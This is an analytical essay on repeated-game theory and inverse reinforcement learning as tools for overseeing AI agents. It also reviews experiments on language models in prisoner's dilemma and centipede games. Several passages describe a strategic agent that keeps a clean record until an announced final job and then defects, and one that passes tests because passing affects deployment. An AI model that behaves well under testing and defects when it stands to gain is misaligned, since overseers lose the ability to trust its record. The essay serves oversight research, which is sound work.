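Whether this applies to an AI agent depends on whether it can treat the last round differently. An agent that keeps no count of the rounds can't, and training may have made another agent about equally reliable in every round. But an agent that reads "this is the final job" in its instructions has the information it needs to treat that job differently. An overseer can test this by giving the agent many series of jobs, announcing the end in only some of them, and comparing how often it defects in the last job. If it defects more often when the end is announced, Seven's condition doesn't apply to it, and its cooperation in earlier jobs is no evidence about what it will do in the last one.

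## When the agent's goals or rationality are in doubt

The unravelling argument requires the client to know the agent's payoffs and that the agent is rational. Most clients would accept that they could be wrong about either. Game theorists represent such doubts with types. A type is a kind of agent that an observer thinks it may be facing, with its own goals or way of choosing. The agent knows its own type, but the observer can only assign a probability to each.

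### Two rounds with a possible tit-for-tat player

Tit for tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose an agent and a client play two rounds with the payoffs from the last section: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one side defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. The client thinks the agent plays tit for tat with probability *p*, perhaps because its developer trained it that way, and is rational with probability 1 − *p*.

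The client defects in round 2, since nothing comes after it. A rational agent can't change that, so it defects in both rounds. Only the client's first move is still open:

| Client's first move | Total against tit for tat | Total against a rational agent | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7*p* |
| Defect | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4*p* |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting once *p* reaches 1/3. The client is fully rational and cares only about its own payoff. It cooperates in round 1 so it can exploit a tit-for-tat player in round 2.

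A one-in-three chance is a large doubt, but much smaller doubts are enough in longer games, because a rational agent then has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player.

### Imitating the cooperative type

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, limits the number of rounds in which either side defects. The limit depends on *p* and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. The proof assumes that each side updates its beliefs by the rules of probability where it can, and that its plan is optimal from every point onwards given those beliefs.

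With the payoffs used here and *n* rounds left, the core of their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the client has just cooperated. A tit-for-tat player would now cooperate, so an agent that defects proves that it is rational. The usual unravelling then leaves both sides with 1 in every later round. Defecting therefore brings the agent at most 5 + (*n* − 1) = *n* + 4.
2. The client can always cooperate until the agent first defects, and defect from then on. This brings 3*n* against tit for tat and at least *n* − 1 against a rational agent. Even if the client defects in the current round, it can secure at least *n* − 3 + 2*p*(*n* − 2) from the rounds after it by going back to cooperation.
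3. A rational agent can imitate tit for tat. The client can exploit an imitator only once before it hits back, so the agent's total is never more than 5 below the client's.
4. If the agent cooperates now, the worst that can happen is that the client defects and the agent gets 0. By steps 2 and 3, imitating tit for tat from then on still brings it at least *n* − 8 + 2*p*(*n* − 2).
5. This is more than *n* + 4 whenever more than 2 + 6/*p* rounds are left. Up to that point, a rational agent does exactly what a tit-for-tat player would do.

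If *p* is 10%, the rational agent imitates tit for tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, and if *p* is 1%, as long as more than 602 remain. The client might still defect to exploit the agent's forgiveness, but it loses more than it gains each time, so it can do this only a limited number of times. In some equilibria it never does. If we exclude every equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for one side without making the other worse off, neither side defects while more than 3 + 6/*p* rounds remain. In a 1,000-round game with *p* at 10%, both sides then cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds.

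These limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, a client that is certain it faces tit for tat should defect only in the last round, while their formula allows defection in the last ten. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it predicts behaviour well.

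Cooperation until near the end is rational even if the client knows that the agent isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as the agent isn't sure that the client knows this. The agent imitates tit for tat in the hope of fooling the client, and the client pretends to be fooled because it profits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues add a further layer, in which the agent knows that it isn't fooling anyone but the client isn't sure that the agent knows. The same result holds for any number of layers, as long as the agent's type isn't common knowledge. An overseer who predicts unravelling from the first round is therefore making the strong assumption that the type is common knowledge.

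The result depends on what the client suspects. Suppose the client suspects that the agent would get only 2.5 by defecting on a cooperator and so prefers mutual cooperation, while everyone knows that the client has the ordinary payoffs. The client will then defect in the last round. An agent with that preference foresees this and defects too, because it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both sides defect throughout, even if the client was right about the agent. Kreps and colleagues find that when the doubts concern only the payoffs of single rounds, both sides must have them for cooperation to be possible. Even then, constant defection is still an equilibrium. An overseer who thinks that an agent "may be cooperative" therefore has to decide whether it would return cooperation as a matter of policy or only prefers to cooperate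 when it expects the other side to.

### Players who settle for nearly the best result

In 1980, the economist Roy Radner offered an explanation of cooperation that doesn't require players to be uncertain about each other's types. His players accept any result within a small margin of the best possible one.

Suppose a dilemma lasts 200 rounds and the client cooperates until the agent defects. The agent's best reply is to cooperate 199 times and defect in the last round, for a total of 602. Cooperating throughout earns 600, only 0.01 less per round. An agent that doesn't mind a shortfall of this size can cooperate to the end.

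An agent might instead average the shortfall over the remaining rounds, so that it tolerates a smaller total shortfall as the end approaches. If both players accept a shortfall of 0.1 per remaining round, they can cooperate until 19 rounds are left and defect in all of those. A player who defected one round earlier would gain 2, which is exactly 0.1 for each of the 20 rounds left at that point. As with tit-for-tat types, the number of rounds with defection stays the same however long the game is.

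Radner's players and those of Kreps and colleagues can produce very similar records for different reasons. Kreps and colleagues' rational agent, which imitates tit for tat, defects at the end for any gain, however small. Radner's agent accepts a small average shortfall, so it may cooperate even in the last round if defecting would gain it little. If defecting in round 200 brought 50 instead of 5, an agent that cooperated throughout would forgo 47, or about 0.24 per round, so one with a margin of 0.01 per round would defect. An overseer who has seen such an agent finish many small jobs honestly still doesn't know how it will finish a large one.

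### What a cooperative record can reveal

Game theorists call behaviour *pooling* when different types do the same thing and *separating* when they do different things. During the long cooperative phase described by Kreps and colleagues, the rational and tit-for-tat types pool. A client that started with a 10% probability that the agent plays tit for tat still has it at 10% after 937 rounds of cooperation, because a rational agent would also have cooperated in those rounds.

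The overseer of an AI agent has the same problem. An agent that values cooperation and an agent that cooperates only while it benefits from doing so will have identical records until the incentive ends, and then only the first will continue to cooperate.

A clean record is still good evidence against carelessness. An agent that cut corners at random in 5% of jobs would have less than a 1 in 28,000 chance of completing two hundred jobs without cutting any. But the record doesn't help to distinguish an agent that values cooperation from one that is waiting for a better opportunity.

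Behaviour can also partially separate types, as in Selten's chain-store game. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, applied the same method to this game before they turned to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the newcomers think the chain may be a tough type that always fights. An ordinary chain still makes 5 if a newcomer stays out and 2 if it shares the market. A newcomer still stays out if she thinks the chance of a fight is at least one half.

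In the last town, only a tough chain would fight, so the newcomer stays out only if she puts the chance that the chain is tough at 50% or more. One town earlier, an ordinary chain may want to fight in order to look tough. A fight would reveal nothing if ordinary chains always fought. But if they never fought, a fight would prove that the chain was tough, and an ordinary chain would want to fight to pass as tough. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain therefore fights only some of the time. If the suspicion that the chain is tough is 25%, an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3. The total chance of a fight is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%, which is enough to keep this newcomer out. If she came in anyway and the chain fought, the suspicion would rise to 50%.

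Each additional town halves the suspicion needed to deter the next newcomer. With twenty towns, a 1% suspicion keeps newcomers out of the first fourteen. An ordinary chain then makes 70 (14 × 5) in those towns, instead of the 28 it would make if everyone knew its type. The chain's argument about reputation therefore works when others have even a slight doubt about its goals, although it failed when everyone knew them.

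To learn about an agent's type, an overseer needs a test in which the types would behave differently. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent values cooperation and an 80% chance that it is strategic. An ordinary job in the middle of a project, in which both types cooperate 99% of the time, leaves the 20% estimate unchanged. But if the first type cooperates in 95% of jobs with no later consequences and the strategic type in 10%, cooperation in such a job raises the estimate to about 70%, while defection lowers it to about 1%.

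However, a test usually has later consequences, because the overseer will act on the result. If a strategic agent would gain 2 by defecting in the test and expects to gain 20 if it gets the job afterwards, it will cooperate whenever this raises its chance of getting the job by more than ten percentage points. The more the overseer relies on a test, the stronger the agent's incentive to pass it, and the less a pass reveals. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that an agent whose goals conflict with the overseer's may reveal itself during testing or behave better in real use if it can't tell whether a task is a test.

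### Many goals fit the same behaviour

So far the observer has started with a short list of types. An overseer without one may try to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward function (a rule that assigns a payoff to each action in each situation) that would make the observed behaviour rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and a closely related one in economics. The method can predict well in familiar conditions. In one study the survey describes, researchers inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside for checking.

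The basic difficulty is that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, as Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A trivial example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good. Other reward functions are more troublesome because they look sensible and fit the agent's past behaviour perfectly but lead to different predictions in new situations.

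Suppose a programming agent always tests its work before delivering it. Two reward functions would explain this:

| | Reward for running the tests | Reward for delivering tested work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants working software | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| The agent wants to run tests | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Skipping the tests brings 0 whether the agent wants working software or wants to run tests, so it runs them. Then the testing program breaks. It still runs, but the work that comes out of it counts as untested. An agent that wants working software would now lose 1 and gain nothing by running the tests, so it stops, while an agent that wants to run tests still gets 2 and keeps running them.

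The second reward function comes from the first by a general recipe known as potential shaping:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *s*′ is the next situation, E is the expected value, and β is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. The function *h* can assign any number to each situation. It works like a loan that the agent receives on entering a situation and repays on leaving it. In the example, β is 1, and *h* is 3 for having tested work in hand and 0 otherwise. The agent gets an extra 3 when it runs the tests and loses 3 when it delivers, so its total stays the same. When the program breaks, the agent still gets the extra 3 for running the tests but never reaches the situation where it would lose 3.

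More data from the same environment doesn't remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to very general sets of situations and actions. It proves that, for agents that choose with some randomness in a fixed environment, behaviour determines the rewards except for potential shaping and changes to rewards that the agent never encounters.

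Backward induction relies on payoffs at off-path nodes, so rewards that an agent never encounters are a particular problem for it. If a four-node centipede project always ends at node 1, an overseer can't tell from this whether ending it at node 3 would give the agent a payoff of 4 or 40. The agent would end the project at node 1 in both cases, because it expects the client to end it at node 2.

An observer may also be unable to tell how much an agent cares. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that larger rewards combined with proportionally larger random errors can produce the same behaviour. In the standard model, an agent that values careful work 1 point more than careless work, and whose errors have a scale of 1, chooses careful work 73% of the time. So does an agent with a difference of 10 points and an error scale of 10. A bonus worth 1 point for careless work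 would make the first agent indifferent, so it would do careful work half the time, while the second would still do so 71% of the time.

### When errors and goals are both unknown

All these methods assume some connection between an agent's goals and its choices, usually that it chooses the best option or close to it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows neither the agent's goals nor how they lead to its choices. They wrote about AI systems that try to infer human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent.

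They explain behaviour by a pair consisting of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into choices, including all its biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Suppose an agent has done its work carefully on every job. At least four explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
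| Careful work | It picks the best option by its goals |
| Careless work | It picks the worst option by its goals |
| Nothing | It carries out a fixed set of responses |
| To take whatever action it is about to take | It looks only at the immediate reward |

More observations can't resolve doubts about the agent's goals or rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observations would add no information.

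Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation over the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program that describes such a pair needs only a short extra step to work out the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third and fourth explanations come close to this minimum because they add almost nothing to a list of what the agent does. The second is about as simple as the first, since adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

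Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each of the agent's biases and how strong it is. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also depend on a programming language in which basic operations are short, because someone could always design a language that gives the correct explanation the shortest program.

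The reversed explanation is harmless to an overseer who only wants to predict behaviour, as long as the agent's way of choosing stays the same. An agent that wants careless work but always picks the option it likes least is as careful as one that wants careful work and picks the option it likes most. The difference matters if further training corrects the agent's mistakes, because the first agent would then become careless. This example is far-fetched, but milder ones aren't. An agent that always takes a reward of 10 now over 16 later may prefer the earlier reward, or it may keep failing to carry out a plan to wait. Improving its planning will change its behaviour only in the second case.

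### Narrowing the possibilities

One remedy is to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which the researchers set the value of giving up the story at zero. This let them separate the pleasure of reading an episode from the hope that later ones would be good. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes the reward function has a simple structure, for instance that most of its entries are zero.

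If such an assumption is wrong, the error may not show up in the data. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with the wrong reward for the reference action can still fit past behaviour perfectly and then make wrong predictions about a new environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard assumptions about how an agent chooses are incorrect in most applications.

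Armstrong and Mindermann think that people can judge one another's goals because they share what the two call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. If an agent deletes a client's file and restores it as soon as someone points this out, most people would call the deletion an error. The behaviour alone doesn't show that it was one, but this seems a reasonable assumption to start from. An overseer can also use evidence other than the agent's choices, such as what its developers rewarded during training or a log showing that it believed the file was a copy. This evidence also requires assumptions, such as that the log is accurate, but these may be easier to check than an assumption about the agent's goals.

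Another remedy is to watch the agent in different environments. In the testing example, the overseer could break the program on purpose and see whether the agent still runs it. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses with a known degree of randomness, observing it in two environments is enough to determine its rewards up to a constant, provided that its actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. Rawat and Rust report a result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future.

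A good estimate of the agent's rewards can be more useful in a new environment than a record of its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A system trained to imitate earlier behaviour failed completely, but one that had learned a reward separately from the effects of the robot's movements developed a new way of crawling.

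But varying the environment helps only if we know how the agent chooses and the agent doesn't adapt its behaviour to the observer. A strategic agent that recognises each environment as a test can act in all of them as an agent with different goals would. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because a planner that picks the worst option for reversed goals behaves the same in every environment as a rational planner with the original goals.

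An overseer who knows an agent's goals and is sure it is rational may still be unable to predict its choice, because the choice also depends on the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is to cure as many patients as possible, and it has learned exactly how well each treatment has worked. Of its past patients, 40% had a certain level of blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 cured all of those who received it, and treatment 0 cured half. The system must now treat patients who all take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level.

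The overseer can't rule out either treatment, although treatment 1 looks like the obvious prediction. The other 60% of patients never had this level of blood pressure, and the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment if they did. The system may believe that treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none. It would then expect success rates of 80% and 40%, and choose treatment 0. Under other beliefs that fit the same data, it would expect 20% from treatment 0 and 80% from treatment 1, and choose treatment 1.

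Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the data limit what the system can believe. In this case, its estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points. The range is wider if the system pursues a goal that merely tends to go with curing patients. For example, if at least 90% of cured patients also count as successes by the system's own standard, the range is −64 to +82 points. The data don't narrow the range at all if the overseer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, or if the system learns that something about its patients has changed but nobody knows how. Observing the system in several environments gives narrower ranges.

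When several agents interact, an observer sees only how each responds to what the others actually do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) examines games in which one player leads and another follows. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover the follower's exact reward, so the paper's target is a reward that would lead to nearly the same best replies. Even that can be impossible to recover from one pair.

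An overseer doesn't always need to identify an agent's goals completely. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. In the testing example, suppose that running the tests now carries an extra penalty of 1. The agent's total from testing falls from 2 to 1 under both reward functions, so both predict that it will go on testing. Both also predict that it will stop if the extra penalty exceeds 2. The overseer can rely on these predictions without knowing whether the agent wants working software or just likes to run tests, but has to find out which before predicting what it will do when the testing program breaks.

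## What people and language models do in these games

Researchers have run these games with people for decades and now also run them with language models, which underlie most current AI agents. In most experiments, players cooperate for longer than backward induction predicts. The reasons are harder to establish, because a player that cooperates may have goals beyond its own payoff, doubt the other player's rationality, or not look ahead.

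### People in the centipede game

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the best-known centipede experiment in 1992. In their four-move game, the first player could take $0.40 and leave the other player $0.10, or pass. Both amounts doubled with every pass, and the player whose turn it was could always take the larger one. Under backward induction, the first player takes the $0.40. Only about 7% of the games ended at the first move, and most ended at the second or third. In a six-move version, about 1% ended at the first move.

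At the fourth and last move, a player could take $3.20 or pass, which left them with $1.60 and gave the other player $6.40. About a quarter of those who got this far passed. Doubts about what the other player would do next can't explain this, because the game was about to end. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that a small share of people are altruists who always pass, and that selfish players pass early on because others may take them for altruists, as in the reputation argument from the previous section.

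Chess players are used to thinking ahead, so two teams of researchers had them play the game. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69% of games between chess players at tournaments ended at the first move. Grandmasters who moved first always stopped immediately. In a laboratory, students who moved first stopped immediately in 3% of games against other students, but in 30% against chess players. The students' choices therefore depended partly on how they expected their opponents to play.

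Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found nearly the opposite in 2011. Their chess players, including the grandmasters, hardly ever stopped at the first move. The same people also played races to 100 like the one in the first section, where backward reasoning alone gives the winning strategy. Many solved these races, but how well they did in them was unrelated to when they stopped in the centipede. The two studies are hard to reconcile, but the races show that people who pass in the centipede may still be able to reason backwards.

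### People with a known last round

In 2018, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reviewed earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran new ones with four and eight rounds. Each participant played many such games with changing partners. At first, cooperation depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds, although backward induction implies that neither should matter. With experience, people cooperated until a certain round and then defected, and this round came earlier as they played more games.

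Unravelling therefore does occur among people, but slowly, over many games. A participant whose partner defects in the last round can defect one round earlier in the next game, without working back from the end. Language models usually start each experimental game with no memory of previous ones, so they can't learn this way. Any unravelling has to come from reasoning within a single game or from what they learned in training.

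### Ten rounds between five language models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested whether models defect when they know which round is last. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each model played one ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The payoffs were the same as in the last two sections. Before each move, the models saw the current round number and all earlier moves.

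All five models cooperated in every round when the researchers told them that the interaction would last *at least* ten rounds. When told it would last exactly ten, four still did, but GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every game and never earlier. It scored 32 (9 × 3 + 5) against each of the other models, which scored 27, and it scored 28 against itself.

The other four models gave up a certain gain by cooperating in round 10. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the five used backward induction, but their games don't establish this for GPT-5. With these payoffs, a rational player should still cooperate in round 9 if it thinks that doing so makes its partner more likely than not to cooperate in round 10. Four of GPT-5's five partners did cooperate in round 10. If GPT-5 expected this, it followed the best possible plan. But a player that notices only that nothing follows round 10 would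 make the same moves. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling GPT-5 that its partner will defect in round 10 and checking whether it then defects in round 9.

Pal and colleagues also asked each model 50 times what it would do in various situations. The first five rows below come from a game of "several rounds", and the last row from a game that the models knew they would play only once. The numbers show how often each model cooperated:

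| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After mutual cooperation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| After mutual defection | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| One-shot game | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

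GPT-4o's answers in the longer game exactly match the grim strategy. Four of the models always defected after a partner exploited them, so a partner that expected this had good reason to cooperate until the last round.

In another test, the researchers told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, and raised it from 1% to 50%. At 50%, grim players can only just sustain cooperation. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 at 1% but only 9 times at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's answers did not change. Llama's answers changed when a probability was stated, but hardly depended on its size. After mutual defection, Llama cooperated 28 times out of 50 when it was told only that there would be several rounds, and at most twice when it was given any probability.

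### The last round for newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models always knew the total number. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another. Nine stronger ones played only against fixed programs, such as tit for tat, grim or constant defection, and met each program once per game. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two:

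| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

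Affonso describes three groups of models. Models like Claude Opus 4.6 keep cooperating through the last round, models like Gemini 3 Pro cooperate until the last round and then defect, and models like GPT-5 Nano defect from the start. He puts last-round cooperation among people at 10% to 20%.

The 57% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 depends partly on the mix of programs it faced, some of which always defected, so it isn't a direct measure of how willing the model is to cooperate at the end. Over the whole game, the model cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The rates also combine several kinds of games. In one of them, players harvest from a shared stock and all get nothing if they take too much, so a rational player may hold back even in the last round.

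The change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative, because the games and opponents stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round 9 and in 41 in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro went from 33 of 61 games to none, and GPT-4.1 went from 32 of 68 to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10, which fits none of the three groups well.

Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until near the end. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognises that nobody can punish a defection in round 10. These games can't show whether it would reason further back, because against tit for tat even a perfect reasoner that understood its opponent would wait until the last round to defect, as in the two-round example in the previous section.

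Affonso suggests that cooperation has become a goal in itself for the Claude models. They mention fairness and mutual benefit in the text they write before choosing, even in the last round. But he concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices, and his experiment can't rule this out.

### Responding to the kind of horizon but not to the round

Smaller models give a clearer example of players that have information about the end of a game but don't use it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot earns each player 0.4 tokens. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for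 each one it puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing in the last round.

In a comparable experiment, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size.

Teo then varied what the models knew about when the game would end. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the end was open than when it was known, which is the direction the theory of repeated games predicts. But when Teo told it that it was in the final round, it contributed its usual amount at four of the five settings for how randomly it chose. He treats the exception as noise. The smaller models didn't react to what they knew about the ending.

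Concern for the other players could explain why the model contributes steadily until the end. It is harder to explain why a model that gives more when the game has no fixed end ignores how many rounds are left. Teo concludes that the model has learned a typical response to each category of game and doesn't work out what to do in the present round. Llama reacts to the mention of a stopping probability regardless of how large that probability is, which also fits this explanation. However, Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of older, fairly small models, and he accepts that larger ones may be capable of backward induction.

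### Language models in the centipede game

In the centipede game, a model can choose the backward-induction moves without understanding the game. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with more than 300 people in two six-node versions. The players divide a sum that starts at 40 and grows by 40 with every pass. Whoever takes gets 75%, and the other player gets 25%. If the player at the sixth node also passes, both get nothing in one version, and each gets half in the other.

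Backward induction gives the same answer for both versions. At the last node, taking 75% is better than getting half or nothing. At every earlier node, taking is better than letting the other player take at the next one, for example 30 instead of 20 at the first node. The first player should therefore take immediately.

The researchers asked the models about each node separately, without letting them reason first, and recorded each model's probability of taking. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most nodes. GPT-5.4 did so from the third node onwards. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split, even at the last node, where it gave up a quarter of the money. In the version that ends with nothing, GPT-5.1 became much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

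GPT-5.1 responded to how the game would end, so it was not passing merely out of habit. It also wasn't maximising its own payoff by backward induction, which prescribes the same moves in both versions. A preference for equal shares would explain its choice at the last node, but so might a learned association with the word "fair" or with equal numbers.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the comprehension test from the original experiment with people. Most passed it more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. So two of the three models that came closest to backward induction usually failed a test on the rules. An overseer who saw only their moves might have thought they were the best reasoners in the group.

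Teo found a similar case in a game where players name a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons it through to the end and expects the others to do so too, they all choose 0. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which Teo had compressed heavily to save memory, averaged about 0.9. A less compressed copy averaged about 44.5, so the low average came from the compression rather than from deep reasoning.

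### Scoring players against the wrong game

Researchers can also make players look irrational by comparing them with the solution to a game they weren't playing. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected a mistake of this kind from the paper's first release. Their models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and could exchange messages. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through to the end. In the first release, they had compared this with the prediction that players who know which round is last will defect throughout.

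But the models had seen only the number of the current round, not when the game would end, and cooperation can be rational in a game with an unknown horizon. The first release had also described the game as having a known maximum length. If the prompt had included one sentence stating that maximum, backward induction would have applied, and the same record of cooperation would have counted as a departure from the theory.

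Their audit also found that a limit on answer length cut some models off before they had answered, and that the experimenters' software then filled in a fixed move without reporting it. Models that reason at length before answering are especially likely to hit such a limit. Some of the recorded choices were therefore not the models' own, and the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, turned out to be invalid.

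### What cooperation in the last round can mean

Suppose the prompt does state the horizon and the software works, and an agent still cooperates in round 10. It may want its partner to do well. It may want to repay the partner for nine rounds of cooperation. Or it may care only about its own payoff but overlook the fact that nothing comes after this round. These explanations lead to different predictions in three tests:

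| Why the agent cooperates | One-shot game | Round 10 with a reminder that nothing follows | Round 10 against a program whose points go to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about its partner | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| It repays past cooperation | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| It overlooks the end | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Pal and colleagues ran the first of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in round 10, the last round of the longer games, but defected in all 50 one-shot games. The one-shot defections count against a general concern for the partner. The models may have cooperated in round 10 to repay earlier cooperation, or because they overlooked that it was the last round. The one-shot prompt included a sentence ruling out further interaction with the other agent, and adding it to the round 10 prompt would be an easy way to test which explanation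 is right.

In an experiment by John Duffy and colleagues, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot that, like the opponent in the last column, followed the grim strategy. Participants knew the robot's strategy, so they had no doubt about what it would do, and they had no reason to be generous to a robot. In a ten-round game against this opponent, the best plan earns 32, while cooperating throughout earns 30. Affonso's stronger models also faced fixed programs, but the prompt didn't disclose this and described the opponent as another player.

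An agent may also cooperate because it is imitating human text, and then its cooperation may not follow from any goal it has in the game. In experiments, people's cooperation mostly declines towards the end, while many of the models either don't react to the last round or stop cooperating completely, so the models aren't simply reproducing how people play. But they may have picked up general advice about cooperation, or discussions of this game. Neutral labels such as L and R don't hide which game it is, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are famous from computer tournaments on the prisoner's dilemma. A better test would use an unfamiliar story and unusual payoffs, and would gradually raise the gain from defecting in the last round. An agent that weighs its partner's interests against its own should defect once the gain is large enough, while one that follows a memorised pattern may not react.

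The wording of the prompt can greatly change what a model chooses. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their game of several rounds. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had cooperated in the first round 50 times out of 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41 times. With it, all three defected every time, while GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate. Defecting is a doubtful way to maximise points in an open-ended game, since two players who always defect get 1 point each per round when they could get 3 by cooperating. The three models seem to associate the instruction with defection without calculating how many points defection would bring.

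This also makes last-round cooperation harder to interpret, because the standard prompt explained the scoring but didn't include an instruction to score as many points as possible. A model that cooperates in round 10 therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers tried the extra sentence only in games without a known end, so those results can't show whether a model recognises the last round.

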